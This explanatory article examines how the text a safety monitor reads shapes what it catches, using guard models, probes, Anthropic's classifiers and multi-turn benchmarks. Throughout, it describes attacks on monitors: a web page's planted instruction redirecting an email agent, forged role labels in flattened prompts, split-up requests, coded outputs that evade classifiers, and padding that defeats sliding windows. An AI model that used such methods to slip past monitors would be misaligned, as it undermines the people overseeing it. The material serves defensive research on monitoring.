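# How a safety monitor's view of a conversation affects what it catches

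## What a safety monitor reads

A safety monitor is a model or classifier that reads users' requests to an AI system, along with the system's replies and actions, and flags whatever looks harmful. Some monitors work live and can hold back a reply or stop an action. Others search stored logs and pick out conversations for human reviewers. AI companies run monitors because training alone does not reliably make a model refuse harmful requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives this reason for Google DeepMind's work on monitors. The need is greater with agents, which are AI systems that browse, run code or send messages on a user's behalf, because they can do harm by acting as well as by writing.

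Before a monitor can read a conversation, someone has to write code that selects parts of the record, turns them into text and puts that text in the monitor's input. This text is the monitor's view. The code is usually short and routine, but it determines much of what the monitor can catch.

### Roles, turns and tokens

Chat software stores a conversation as a list of messages, or turns. Each turn has a role that labels the source of its text. The system role holds the operator's standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the user role holds what the person typed, and the assistant role holds what the model wrote. Some models also write out reasoning before they answer. Agent conversations also include tool calls (requests for actions such as opening a web page) and tool outputs (the data returned). The transcript is the full record, including the roles and the order of the turns.

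Suppose a company runs an email assistant, and a short session with it leaves six entries.

| Entry | Role | Content | Who wrote the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System | Standing rules: the assistant may read web pages, and may send mail only to people the user has named | The company |
| 2 | User | A request to summarise a web page about a museum project and email the summary to a colleague, Ruth | The user |
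| 3 | Assistant (tool call) | A fetch of that page | The agent |
| 4 | Tool output | The text of the page, including a planted sentence that tells AI assistants to send any summary to a certain outside address | Whoever last edited the page |
| 5 | Assistant | A comment that the summary is ready and about to go out | The agent |
| 6 | Assistant (tool call) | A proposed email containing the summary, to that outside address | The agent |

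The email has not gone out yet, so a monitor can still stop it. The planted sentence is a prompt injection, meaning text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction. A leaked summary of a museum project hurts nobody, but if the same six entries had a payroll file in place of the web page, they would record a theft.

The application sets each message's role, and the model does not generate it, according to OpenAI's (2024) document on how its models should behave. The document also describes the user role as partly a catch-all for data that developers want to give the model. Anthropic points out that the Claude interface, unlike some others, has no separate tool role. Its *Handle tool calls* instructs developers to return a tool's result inside a message whose role is "user", with a block type that marks it as a tool result. In that format, entry 4 arrives as a user message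 although the user wrote none of it. Monitoring code that copies only the role and the text will present the planted sentence as the user's own words.

A language model reads one sequence of tokens, which are numbers that stand for pieces of text. A chat template, a fixed format that comes with each model, turns the list of messages into that sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* shows one short chat formatted for two models fine-tuned from the same base. One template wraps each user message in a pair of instruction marks and leaves the assistant's text unmarked, while the other puts a role marker before every message. Hugging Face warns that a model given the wrong marks performs drastically worse. Many templates can also end with the opening of an assistant turn, because without it the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

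The marks are usually special tokens, which are reserved numbers that ordinary text should not be able to produce. In the harmony format, which OpenAI (2025) published for its open-weight gpt-oss models, token 200006 opens a message, a header names the role, token 200008 marks the start of the content and token 200007 ends the message. A web page can contain the same characters as one of these marks, but if the software encodes the page as ordinary text, those characters become other numbers and the model still has a signal of who wrote what. Harmony has five roles, which OpenAI ranks from highest to lowest priority for cases where instructions conflict: system, developer, user, assistant and tool.

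OpenAI's guide also advises developers to drop a model's earlier reasoning from its next input once a turn has ended in a final reply, except where the reasoning surrounds a tool call. A monitor that gets a copy of the model's input late in a session will therefore miss earlier reasoning that the logs may still hold.

### Guard models, judges and probes

A guard model is a language model trained to label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. The best-known family began with *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani et al., 2023), which fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. The guard answers with the word "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that first token serves as a score. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud et al., 2026) describes a newer design that reads 14 category scores directly from the model's internal state instead of generating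 a written answer. It takes these scores at the last token of the message under review, with earlier turns as context. This guard covers user requests and assistant replies in English, and the paper leaves agent transcripts with tool calls to future work.

A judge is a general language model prompted for a verdict. It needs no special training. The developer writes a detection prompt, appends the text and parses the answer. Judges handle unfamiliar material better than small classifiers, but they are expensive. Kramár and colleagues point out that running a comparably capable model over every interaction could double the cost of the service.

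A probe reads no text at all. It is a small classifier that takes in the monitored model's activations, the vectors of numbers the model computes internally for each token. In the simplest version, a linear probe, the developer learns one weight vector *w*, multiplies it with the activation vector *x* of each token and averages over the *n* tokens:

score = (1/*n*) × (*w*·*x*₁ + *w*·*x*₂ + … + *w*·*x*ₙ)

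If the score passes a threshold, the system intervenes. The model already computes the activations to answer the user, so the only extra computation is the arithmetic for the score. Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with a language model by setting two thresholds. Their system allows requests that score below the lower threshold, classifies those above the upper one as harmful, and sends only the cases in between to the language model. With about 8% of cases sent on, the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars are wide. Google has since put probes of this kind into the public version of Gemini.

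Most decisions about views concern guard models and judges. A probe has no prompt of its own. Its input is whatever the monitored model was given, in that model's chat template and with the special tokens in place. The developer therefore doesn't have to rebuild the conversation as text, and *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) uses the same property to make predictions while the model is still generating. However, a probe is tied to one version of one model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) contrasts this with text monitors such as Llama Guard, which read prompts and outputs and do not depend on how a particular checkpoint represents them.

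### The Llama Guard prompt

Many guard models still follow the prompt that Llama Guard introduced. Meta's documentation for Llama Guard 4, a version with 12 billion parameters, lays it out in this order:

1. A task sentence: check for unsafe content in the messages of one named role, either User or Agent.
2. A list of unsafe categories, from violent crimes to code interpreter abuse, between two marker lines.
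3. The conversation, between two more marker lines, with the word "User" or "Agent" and a colon in front of each message.
4. A closing instruction to assess "ONLY THE LAST" message of the named role, and to answer "safe" or "unsafe", with the violated categories on a second line.

In Meta's example for the previous version, a user asks about the colour of an apple and then about the colour of the sky. The guard has to assess only the second answer, that the sky is blue. Meta requires the developer to leave out the agent's reply when the guard checks a user's message, and to include both the message and the reply when it checks a reply.

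Turning a structured transcript into a single text like this is called flattening. The roles are either written into the text as ordinary words or lost. The whole prompt, from the task sentence to the closing instruction, then goes into one user message in Llama Guard's own chat template, so the developer's instructions and the text being checked both have the user role.

Meta states that the section markers are normal text, not special tokens, and the speaker labels are ordinary words too. Anyone whose text ends up inside the conversation block can therefore forge role markers by typing the same characters, which become the same tokens as the genuine markers. Even without an attacker, nothing in the token sequence definitively marks where one message ends and the next begins. The guard has to infer this from the layout, as a person would with a pasted chat log, so what counts as "the last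 message" depends on that inference.

The format also has only two labels, User and Agent, but the email session above has more than two sources. There is no label for system prompts, reasoning or tool outputs, so a developer who wants the guard to read the fetched page must mislabel it as User or Agent.

Developers still use the layout despite this. *AgentDoG* (2026), a project on guard models for agents, reproduces the Llama Guard template next to a second one with the same kind of marker lines. NVIDIA's *Prompt Templates* keeps the basic structure but has the guard rate the user's message and the agent's reply together and answer in a structured data format. *SentGuard* (2026), which checks replies as they are being written, puts the user's query and the unfinished reply into a conversation block with User and Agent labels.

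Similar monitors can format their input differently, and some of the details are easy to miss. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) releases a guard whose template puts the policy in the system message, follows it with the flattened dialogue in a user message, and ends with a line naming the target. The template chooses the target by the role of the last message. It also drops any system prompt the caller passes in, without warning, so if a developer passes in all six entries of the email session, the guard won't see the company's rules. Because the policy comes first and the target last, trimming a long input from the right cuts off the message to be judged, and trimming from the left cuts off the policy. Oblakov and colleagues advise integrators to shorten the conversation in between.

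### A view as a function of the transcript

These cases have a common form. A view is a function that takes a transcript and returns the text a monitor receives, and it makes four choices:

- what to include, which covers both the selection of entries and the cuts that a length limit forces;
- how to treat untrusted text, for instance whether to pass it on whole, summarise it, mark it as data or leave it out;
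- how to label speakers, with special tokens, with words or with nothing;
- where to put the result in the monitor's prompt, relative to the policy and the instructions.

The view *V* turns the transcript *T* into the text that the monitor *M* reads, so the verdict is *M*(*V*(*T*)). Mohammadi (2026) concludes in *trajectory-judge* that if two runs differ but *V* gives the same text for both, the monitor must treat them alike. If the monitor samples its answers at random, it is still equally likely to flag either run. A larger model or a longer chain of reasoning cannot help, because the text doesn't contain the difference. Mohammadi exempts monitors that can look things up themselves, for example by querying a database.

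Other researchers define what the monitor reads slightly differently. In *ScopeJudge*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) study a judge that approves or rejects each tool call before it runs. They define a "transcript strategy" as a function that takes the transcript so far and the proposed call and returns the judge's context. They sort what can go into that context by who controls it. The operator wrote the policy and the user message, an attacker may have written the tool outputs, and the agent's own reasoning is suspect if the agent is. This sorting fits their setting, in which a security tester runs the agent, but in a public chatbot the user may well be the attacker.

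*UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition with six dimensions: the target of the judgment, the interaction structure, the agents involved, the span of context, the policy, and the format of the text. The target and the policy are arguably parts of the question put to the monitor, not the record it reads. Separating the question from the record is useful because a developer can change one without changing the other.

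Published comparisons do not always hold the view still. *RePolicy* (2026) tests 19 existing models on 7,369 recorded agent runs, and its appendix sets out how each run had to be reshaped to fit each model:

- General-purpose models got the full record as structured data, with a role for every turn.
- Llama Guard 4 got a role-labelled transcript as a single user message.
- WildGuard and the four-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard have one slot for a request and one for a response, so all the user turns went into the first, and everything the agent did and everything its tools returned went into the second.
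- The eight-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard got the whole transcript through its interface for checking prompts.

The two Qwen3Guard models therefore differ in view as well as size, so a gap between their scores cannot be attributed to size alone. In the smaller model's second slot, the planted sentence from the email session would count as part of the agent's own response. For guards with an input cap, *RePolicy* cuts the middle of a long record and keeps the beginning and end, because these usually contain the request and the final behaviour. But a planted instruction has to come after the request and before the action it causes, so it will often be in the middle.

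### One transcript, four views

Mohammadi's point about identical views suggests that we can examine any view by looking for a harmless run that would look exactly the same through it as a harmful one, such as the email session.

A monitor that reads only the last message gets entry 6, an email with a recipient address and a summary of a museum project. It cannot determine whether anyone asked for the email, because entry 6 would be identical if the user had asked the agent to send the summary to that address. With this view, the monitor can catch little besides emails whose text is harmful in itself.

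*Request plus action.* A monitor that reads entries 2 and 6 can compare what the user wanted with what the agent is about to do. An outside address for a colleague looks a bit odd, but Ruth might work for a partner firm, and the company's system prompt might contain a staff list with her address at that firm. The monitor sees neither the operator's rules nor anything the agent read, so it cannot tell a leak from a correct delivery. If it flags all such emails, it will annoy users whose colleagues have outside addresses.

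*Calls without outputs.* Now the monitor gets the system prompt, the request, the page fetch and the proposed email (entries 1, 2, 3 and 6). It can see that the system prompt has no staff list, so the agent didn't get the address from one there. It can also see that the agent opened a page and then produced an address that appears in neither the system prompt nor the request. It cannot see how the page led to the address. A museum project page could list Ruth as the contact, with her address at the partner firm, in which case the agent did well to find it. This view does keep the planted sentence from reaching the monitor directly and persuading it, but the agent can still copy an attacker's words into the arguments of its calls.

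*Everything flattened.* Flattening all six entries into one text, with a one-word label before each, shows the monitor where the address came from. The monitor can now recognise the injection as an injection, which matters to whoever has to clean up afterwards. But the planted sentence is also now part of the monitor's own input, and because the monitor is a language model too, the sentence may influence it. The labels are also ordinary words, so the monitor cannot be certain who wrote which line. If the flattening is careless, a session in which the user really sent a second message naming the outside address can produce the same text as one in which the web page contains a line imitating that message.

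A safety monitor can reach different verdicts on the same session depending on which view of it the monitor reads. Researchers measure this with the flip rate, the share of cases whose verdict changes when only the view changes.

### Counting catches and false alarms

To say how well a monitor works with a given view, researchers run it on cases whose true labels they know and sort the results into four groups. Oblakov and colleagues scored their guard on 945 assistant replies in Russian, and the rates they report correspond to these counts:

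| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 51 | 10 | 61 |
| Harmless replies | 23 | 861 | 884 |
| Total | 74 | 871 | 945 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, here 51 of 61, or 84%. The other ten are misses. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 51 of 74, or 69%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, 23 of 884, or 2.6%. F1 combines recall and precision through their harmonic mean,

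F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which comes to 0.76. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a monitor cannot earn a high F1 by flagging everything.

When Oblakov and colleagues ran the same guard on the same replies in a second test program, it raised fifteen more false alarms and missed one more harmful reply. The false positive rate rose only slightly, to 4.3%, but precision fell from 69% to 57% because harmless replies outnumber harmful ones by more than fourteen to one.

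F1 also depends on where the developer sets the threshold, and models with similar F1 scores can differ widely at a stricter one. Ovalle and colleagues compared their guard with a prompted general model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on harmful user requests. The F1 scores were almost equal, at 88.8% and 88.5%. When they limited each model to flagging at most 5% of the safe requests, their guard caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. The scores of prompted reasoning models cluster near 0 and 1, so a stricter threshold removes many correct flags along with the false ones. For a team that can review only a limited number of flags a day, recall at a fixed false positive rate is more useful than F1.

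Recall, the share of faulty runs that a monitor flags, can mislead when reported alone. Mohammadi built a simulated customer-support desk, copied correct runs by a scripted agent, and inserted one fault into each copy, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check. Four of the six types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge with 14 billion parameters, which received only the user's request and the final reply, flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on which of those four types it was. The judge could not have detected these faults, because its input for each faulty run was identical to its input for the correct run. Its verdicts were also identical in all 151 pairs that Mohammadi could compare. It flagged certain kinds of request whether or not the run was faulty, and some of the faulty runs happened to involve those requests.

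Mohammadi therefore subtracts the flag rate on the correct runs from the flag rate on their faulty copies. For this judge and these faults, the difference is zero. When the same model received every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faulty runs in these four groups and none of 100 correct runs, a difference of 1.00. Part of that gain comes from the instruction, since the difference was 0.69 when the model saw every step but was asked only about the reply. These are artificial faults in a small simulated world, and real agents make messier mistakes, but the zero doesn't depend on that because it follows from what the judge was shown.

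## Judging a reply together with its request

A classifier that monitors a single exchange in a chat without tools can read the user's request, the model's reply, or both. Researchers have compared these three designs mostly on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety training. Jailbreaks are a hard test for all three because the attacker writes the whole request and can also steer the wording of the reply.

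### Request, reply or both

An input classifier reads only the request, so it can stop an exchange before the model replies, but it has to predict what the reply will be. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) first built a defence that used a classifier to score each request and added protection only to the risky ones. The classifier passed 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and those 116 accounted for 73% of all successful attacks on the design. Bayoumi and colleagues then dropped the classifier and protected every request.

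An output classifier reads only the reply, which contains any harmful information the user gets and is much shorter than the input. In 1,000 Claude.ai exchanges that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) sampled in *Constitutional Classifiers*, inputs averaged about 19,300 tokens and replies about 600. Bayoumi and colleagues argue that checking the reply in a fresh context is also more secure, because the check isn't exposed to the attacker's text. In their final design, the model rereads its own reply, seeing only that reply and an instruction to look for harm. Combined with some hardening of the prompt, this cut attack success on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, from 34.0% to 9.7%. The best defence that worked on the prompt alone cut it to 20.3%. However, when the attacker had ten attempts at each request, success rose to 45.0%, compared with 74.3% without a defence. The model also refused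 more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, 19.6% instead of 9.6%.

Reading only the reply doesn't fully isolate the classifier from the attacker either, because an attacker can get the model to write text aimed at the classifier. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried this on five existing classifier set-ups and broke all of them, including three that read only replies.

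Wang and colleagues use "transcript classifier" for a design that reads the reply together with the request, which Anthropic later called an "exchange classifier". The 2024 results give this design mixed support. Wang and colleagues scored each classifier by the share of ordinary requests it would have to refuse in order to catch every successful jailbreak, and counted anything above 5% as a failure. In one attack, a second language model kept rewriting the jailbreak prompt until it got through. The three reply-only classifiers needed to refuse at most 0.35% of ordinary requests, while Llama Guard 2, which read both the request and the reply, needed to refuse 5.8% with a short prompt and 6.5% with a full one. This shows that reading the request as well as the reply is not enough by itself. It doesn't show that reading only the reply is better, because the classifiers also differed in size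 and training.

Wang and colleagues built a transcript classifier on GPT-4o that worked through a checklist before giving a verdict. It needed to refuse only 0.12% for four kinds of attack. But one of 321 ready-made jailbreaks consistently got past it. The classifier answered only yes or no, so it had no threshold to tighten.

### Anthropic's 2025 system

Sharma and colleagues built Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers as a pair, one for inputs and one for outputs. The classifiers are named after a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content that a language model uses to generate training examples. They were mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, where a single strategy gets detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field such as chemical weapons.

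The input classifier gives one verdict on the whole prompt. The output classifier gives a new score after every token, because users expect to see a reply while the model is still writing it. The score at token *t* estimates whether the finished reply will be harmful:

score(*t*) = *p*(the full reply is harmful | tokens 1 to *t*)

When the score passes a threshold, the system cuts the reply off, but the user keeps whatever has already appeared. In a test on 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts, 1.17% already contained harmful information when the classifier stopped them.

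The pair reduced the success rate of a large set of synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It used 23.7% more computation and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. An earlier, stricter prototype had withstood an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attacks by 183 active participants, but it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. In February 2025, Anthropic put a later version online for a week and invited the public to break it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people tried and that one entry was a universal jailbreak. The most successful strategies included using ciphers and replacing dangerous words with innocent ones, both of which make a reply harder to judge by itself.

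Sharma and colleagues had anticipated this weakness in the output classifier. To cover it, they trained the input classifier to block any attempt to set up coded communication and any request for a reply that nobody could understand without the request.

### What two separate checks miss

A year later, in January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported two kinds of attack that got past both classifiers.

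In a *reconstruction attack*, the attacker breaks a harmful request into pieces and scatters them through a long, harmless-looking text. None of the pieces looks dangerous, so the input classifier can only detect the request if it puts them together. The guarded model does this because the attacker instructs it to in the prompt. If the output classifier would flag the answer, the attacker also asks the model to disguise it.

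*Output obfuscation* targets the output classifier by having the model write its answer in a form that hides the subject. Some replies use standard encodings, which a good classifier can decode without seeing the request. Others use a code set up in the request, in which everyday words stand for dangerous substances. Without the request, such a reply appears to be about everyday things.

Better training cannot fully fix this, for the reason Mohammadi gave about identical views. Suppose a puzzle fan invents a word code and gets a harmless reply in it, and a cook asks about flavourings and gets an ordinary answer. An attacker sends the puzzle fan's request and gets back the cook's answer, word for word, but under the code it is about something else. If the input classifier passes the puzzle fan's request and the output classifier passes the cook's answer, they will pass the attacker's exchange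 too. Two separate checks can prevent this only by blocking one of the harmless users, and the 2025 system made that trade-off by treating all coded set-ups as suspect.

These attacks have a drawback for the attacker, since a model reasons less well when it has to decode a request and disguise its answer. Cunningham and colleagues tried two of them on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The size of the gap between the two worried the researchers, because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

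### The exchange classifier

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with one classifier that reads both sides. It works in this order:

1. It reads the prompt by itself, as an input classifier would, and can block it.
2. When the model starts to reply, the classifier receives the new tokens in batches and scores them as a continuation of the prompt.
3. If the score passes the threshold at any point, the system stops the reply.

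The software stores the classifier's computations for text it has already processed, so the classifier does not have to process the whole prompt again for each new batch. Cunningham and colleagues found that their standard input classifier, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5, also worked well on exchanges without special training, so they kept running it during the reply and left out the output classifier.

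They expected this to help against both kinds of attack. A word code is easier to recognise when its definition is in view. In a reconstruction attack the model often begins its reply by reassembling the pieces, and the result tends to look like the ciphers that input classifiers learn to block. (Harm that builds over many turns is a separate problem, and so is the review of an agent's tool calls.)

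To test the system, Anthropic paid outsiders to attack it. Participants looked for one strategy that would get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, for a maximum reward of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the round. Language models graded each answer against a list of details an unguarded model would supply, and an answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the unguarded model's score. An attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions was a "high-risk vulnerability". Because some systems faced many more attempts than others, Cunningham and colleagues compare vulnerabilities per attempt.

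The old pair had 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, and the exchange classifier had two in 226,000, so the rate fell by slightly more than half. Four attacks on the old pair got answers to all eight questions, and the people who found these attacks reported spending 27 hours on average. Only one attack on the exchange classifier got all eight answers, and it took 100 hours to find.

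These counts are small. At the old rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four vulnerabilities. If the two systems were equally robust, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer of the fifteen vulnerabilities by chance about one time in four. The size of the model reading the replies also changed, from one smaller than Haiku in the old pair to Haiku in the new system. Testing the effect of the view fairly would require a Haiku-sized classifier that reads only replies, which the comparison lacks. The guarded models differed as well (Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the old pair, Claude Opus 4 for the new system), although Cunningham and colleagues think this mattered little. The logical argument for the wider view is strong, but the measured size of the benefit is uncertain.

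Some attacks get past exchange classifiers even though these classifiers read both the request and the reply. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) describes tests with 25 harmful biology prompts on three Claude models. One attack got past Anthropic's deployed exchange classifier 92% to 100% of the time, and the models lost less than 5% of their capability, much less than with older disguises.

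The defences have also changed since then. After Amazon researchers got around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique more than 99% of the time, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The new classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in any of the areas of misuse it covers. That result is for the whole product, including the model's own safety training, so it is weak evidence of how much the classifier's view contributes.

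### A cheap first stage, then a probe

The exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the old pair of classifiers because a larger model now read the replies. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computation in two steps.

They first built a cascade. A small exchange classifier, about a third the size of the main one, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious, about 10% of the total, to the main classifier. Its flags only trigger this second check, so it can raise many false alarms without annoying users. The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but a factor of three came from a newer, more efficient main classifier.

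Cunningham and colleagues then replaced the small classifier with a linear probe on the guarded model's activations. The model has already processed the request when it computes the activations for its reply, so the probe also judges the reply in context. They estimate that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion.

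Training a probe to score an unfinished reply is awkward, because the labels apply to whole exchanges and a harmful exchange usually has a harmless beginning. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to distrust harmless beginnings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's raw scores over the last 16 tokens, which gives a smoothed score *z*ₜ at each token, and weight that token's share of the training error by

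*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ) / Σₛ exp(*z*ₛ)

where the sum runs over the tokens *s* of the exchange. A token with a score of 3 counts about 150 times as much as a token with a score of −2. In a harmful exchange, the probe can give the opening a low score at almost no penalty, provided that it gives a high score later. In a harmless exchange, a single confident alarm dominates the error. That is appropriate, because in use a single alarm can stop a reply.

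In the final system, the probe watches every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The two scores then decide together:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In Google DeepMind's cascade, the language model alone decides the uncertain cases. Cunningham and colleagues also count the probe's score in those cases, because the probe and the text classifier make different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, the probe and the text classifier agreed less in their rankings than two text classifiers did, and combining them let fewer attacks through than using either alone. The best weights were chosen on the test data, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, but equal weights did almost as well.

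### Which change brought which gain

The table gives the results for all four systems, with compute relative to the old pair.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per million attempts | Compute | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
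| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Moving to the exchange classifier was the only step that changed what the monitor sees, and it coincided with the largest drop in vulnerabilities. Refusals also fell by about half. Computation rose at this step, so none of the later savings in computation come from the wider view.

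The cascade made the system much cheaper without changing the vulnerability rate. The table doesn't include the universal jailbreaks that expert attackers outside the reward programme found for the system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The probe brought another eightfold saving. The final system also had the lowest vulnerability rate, and nobody found a universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. But attackers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, and at the cascade's rate they would have found one or two, so the lower rate is weak evidence of an improvement. The recorded attacks are better evidence that the probe makes the system more robust.

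All three later systems read the whole exchange. Together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with about nineteen expected at the old rate. This makes it more likely that the improvement is real, although Anthropic had also moved to newer classifiers and replaced four of the eight questions.

The final system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Its refusal rate was 0.05%, measured over a month in which it ran in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the 2025 system's 0.38%. Most of that drop did not come from the exchange view, since Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old pair already refused only 0.073%. The 0.38% is also an uncertain baseline, because it was a difference measured on 5,000 conversations and was not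 statistically significant.

### Blocking before the reply begins

There are still reasons to check the request separately. If the monitor blocks the request, the user sees no part of a harmful reply, and the company doesn't pay to generate one. Stopping a reply halfway is less reliable. During the 2025 tests, a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until Sharma and colleagues traced it to this error.

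Input classifiers can also catch many attacks. On a sample of prompts from those tests, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against Claude's safety training alone, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with both input and output classifiers. Sharma and colleagues added the input classifier first, so it screened the easy cases first.

An early verdict also lets the system do something other than refuse. When a biology classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the system sends the request to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because dangerous and medical questions can look alike. Retraining the classifier on more carefully drawn rules later cut the number of diverted requests by about 85%.

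An exchange classifier that scores the prompt before the reply begins can also do all of this. A separate input classifier is therefore most useful where the exchange check runs only on finished replies, or where a model that uses little compute can reject obvious cases before one that uses more reads them. The input classifier should not be able to exempt a request from later checks, as it could in Bayoumi and colleagues' first design, because every harmful request it misses then reaches the model with no protection.

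## Judging a conversation of many turns

A user can spread a harmful request over several turns. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful task into steps that each look harmless. In an escalation attack, the user starts with a general question and moves a little closer to the forbidden one at each turn, often by building on the model's last reply.

A monitor that reads only the newest message can miss harm that depends on earlier messages, because the same newest message could end a harmless conversation. For example, a request to send a finished email to a list of addresses is routine if the earlier turns produced a newsletter, but it is part of a fraud if they produced a fake notice from a bank.

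Some ordinary software has this narrow view by default. Drupal, a system for building websites, offers a guardrail that sends chat messages to a moderation service before the model receives them. Drupal's *Moderation Guardrail* documents a setting called "Scan all user messages", which is off by default, so the guardrail checks only the latest one. Even with the setting on, the guardrail sends each user message separately, so the service never checks two messages together, and nothing checks the model's replies. Kaushik, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, found a similar weakness in a filter for chat between people.

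### What each view forgets

A developer has four main options for a long conversation.

| View | What the monitor reads at each turn | What it forgets |
|---|---|---|
| Last message | The newest message | Everything before it |
| Sliding window | The last few turns | Anything older, such as a purpose the user stated at the start |
| Full history | Every turn so far | Nothing in this conversation, but it never had the user's other conversations |
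| Running summary or score | The newest message and a short record carried over from the previous turn | Whatever the record left out |

An attacker can defeat a sliding window by putting enough harmless turns between the parts of a harmful request. Once a conversation exceeds the monitor's length limit, a full history also becomes a window, often without anyone noticing.

A running record works differently. If *m*ₜ is the message at turn *t*, the monitor updates its record *s* by some rule *g*:

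*s*ₜ = *g*(*s*ₜ₋₁, *m*ₜ)

If two conversations leave the monitor with the same record, it can't tell their earlier turns apart. A summary can leave out a detail that seemed unimportant at turn 3 but matters at turn 12. A single score keeps even less information, since a suspicion of 0.4 doesn't show what caused it.

Reading the full history takes the most computation. If each of *n* turns has *L* tokens and the monitor runs after every turn, it reads *L* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. For 20 turns of 300 tokens, that is 63,000 tokens, compared with 27,000 for a five-turn window and 6,000 for the last message alone. Software that stores earlier computations can avoid most of the repeated work, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does, but only if new text always goes at the end. A sliding window prevents this reuse because its beginning changes at every turn.

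### Requests split into harmless parts

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured how much the conversation history helps monitors catch decomposition attacks. They took 582 harmful tasks, each of which other researchers had split into three to thirteen harmless-looking requests, and had a language model play the agent and its tools. They then ran monitors on these conversations, on versions with harmless requests mixed in, and on 583 harmless conversations.

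One of their measures is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one:

AUROC = P(score of a harmful case > score of a harmless case)

AUROC is 0.5 for a monitor that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect one. It doesn't depend on a threshold or on the base rate, the share of cases that are harmful. The table shows results for one monitor model, Gemma 4, with recall measured at a threshold that flags at most 10% of harmless conversations.

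| What the monitor read and rated | AUROC | Recall | First flag on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, rating its action | 0.904 | 78% | 33% |
| The full history, rating the agent's current action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% |
| The full history, rating the requests taken together | 0.960 | 96% | 17% |
| Quotations selected from the full history | 0.953 | 93% | 50% |

The top two rows are the fairest comparison because they differ only in the monitor's view. Seeing the full history raised recall by 16 percentage points, but the single-message monitor's recall is unstable. When Pramod and colleagues resampled the conversations, that monitor had no usable threshold within the 10% limit in 12% of the samples.

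The last column counts flags that came between the agent's first clearly harmful commitment and the action that completed the user's goal. Most of the other flags came too early. The monitor that rated the requests together often flagged the user's message just before the agent's first harmful step, which many developers would be happy with. If those flags are counted too, it is comparable to the monitor in the second row. Other early flags fell on preparatory steps, and one of the 21 that the researchers inspected came before anything harmful had appeared, when a reviewer would struggle to justify a block.

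History can also lead a monitor to flag a conversation in which the agent did nothing harmful. Pramod and colleagues copied the harmful conversations and changed each copy so that the agent refuses at the first harmful step. With most of the models tested, monitors that rated the agent's action still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. The user did attempt something harmful, so whether these flags are mistakes depends on what the flag is for.

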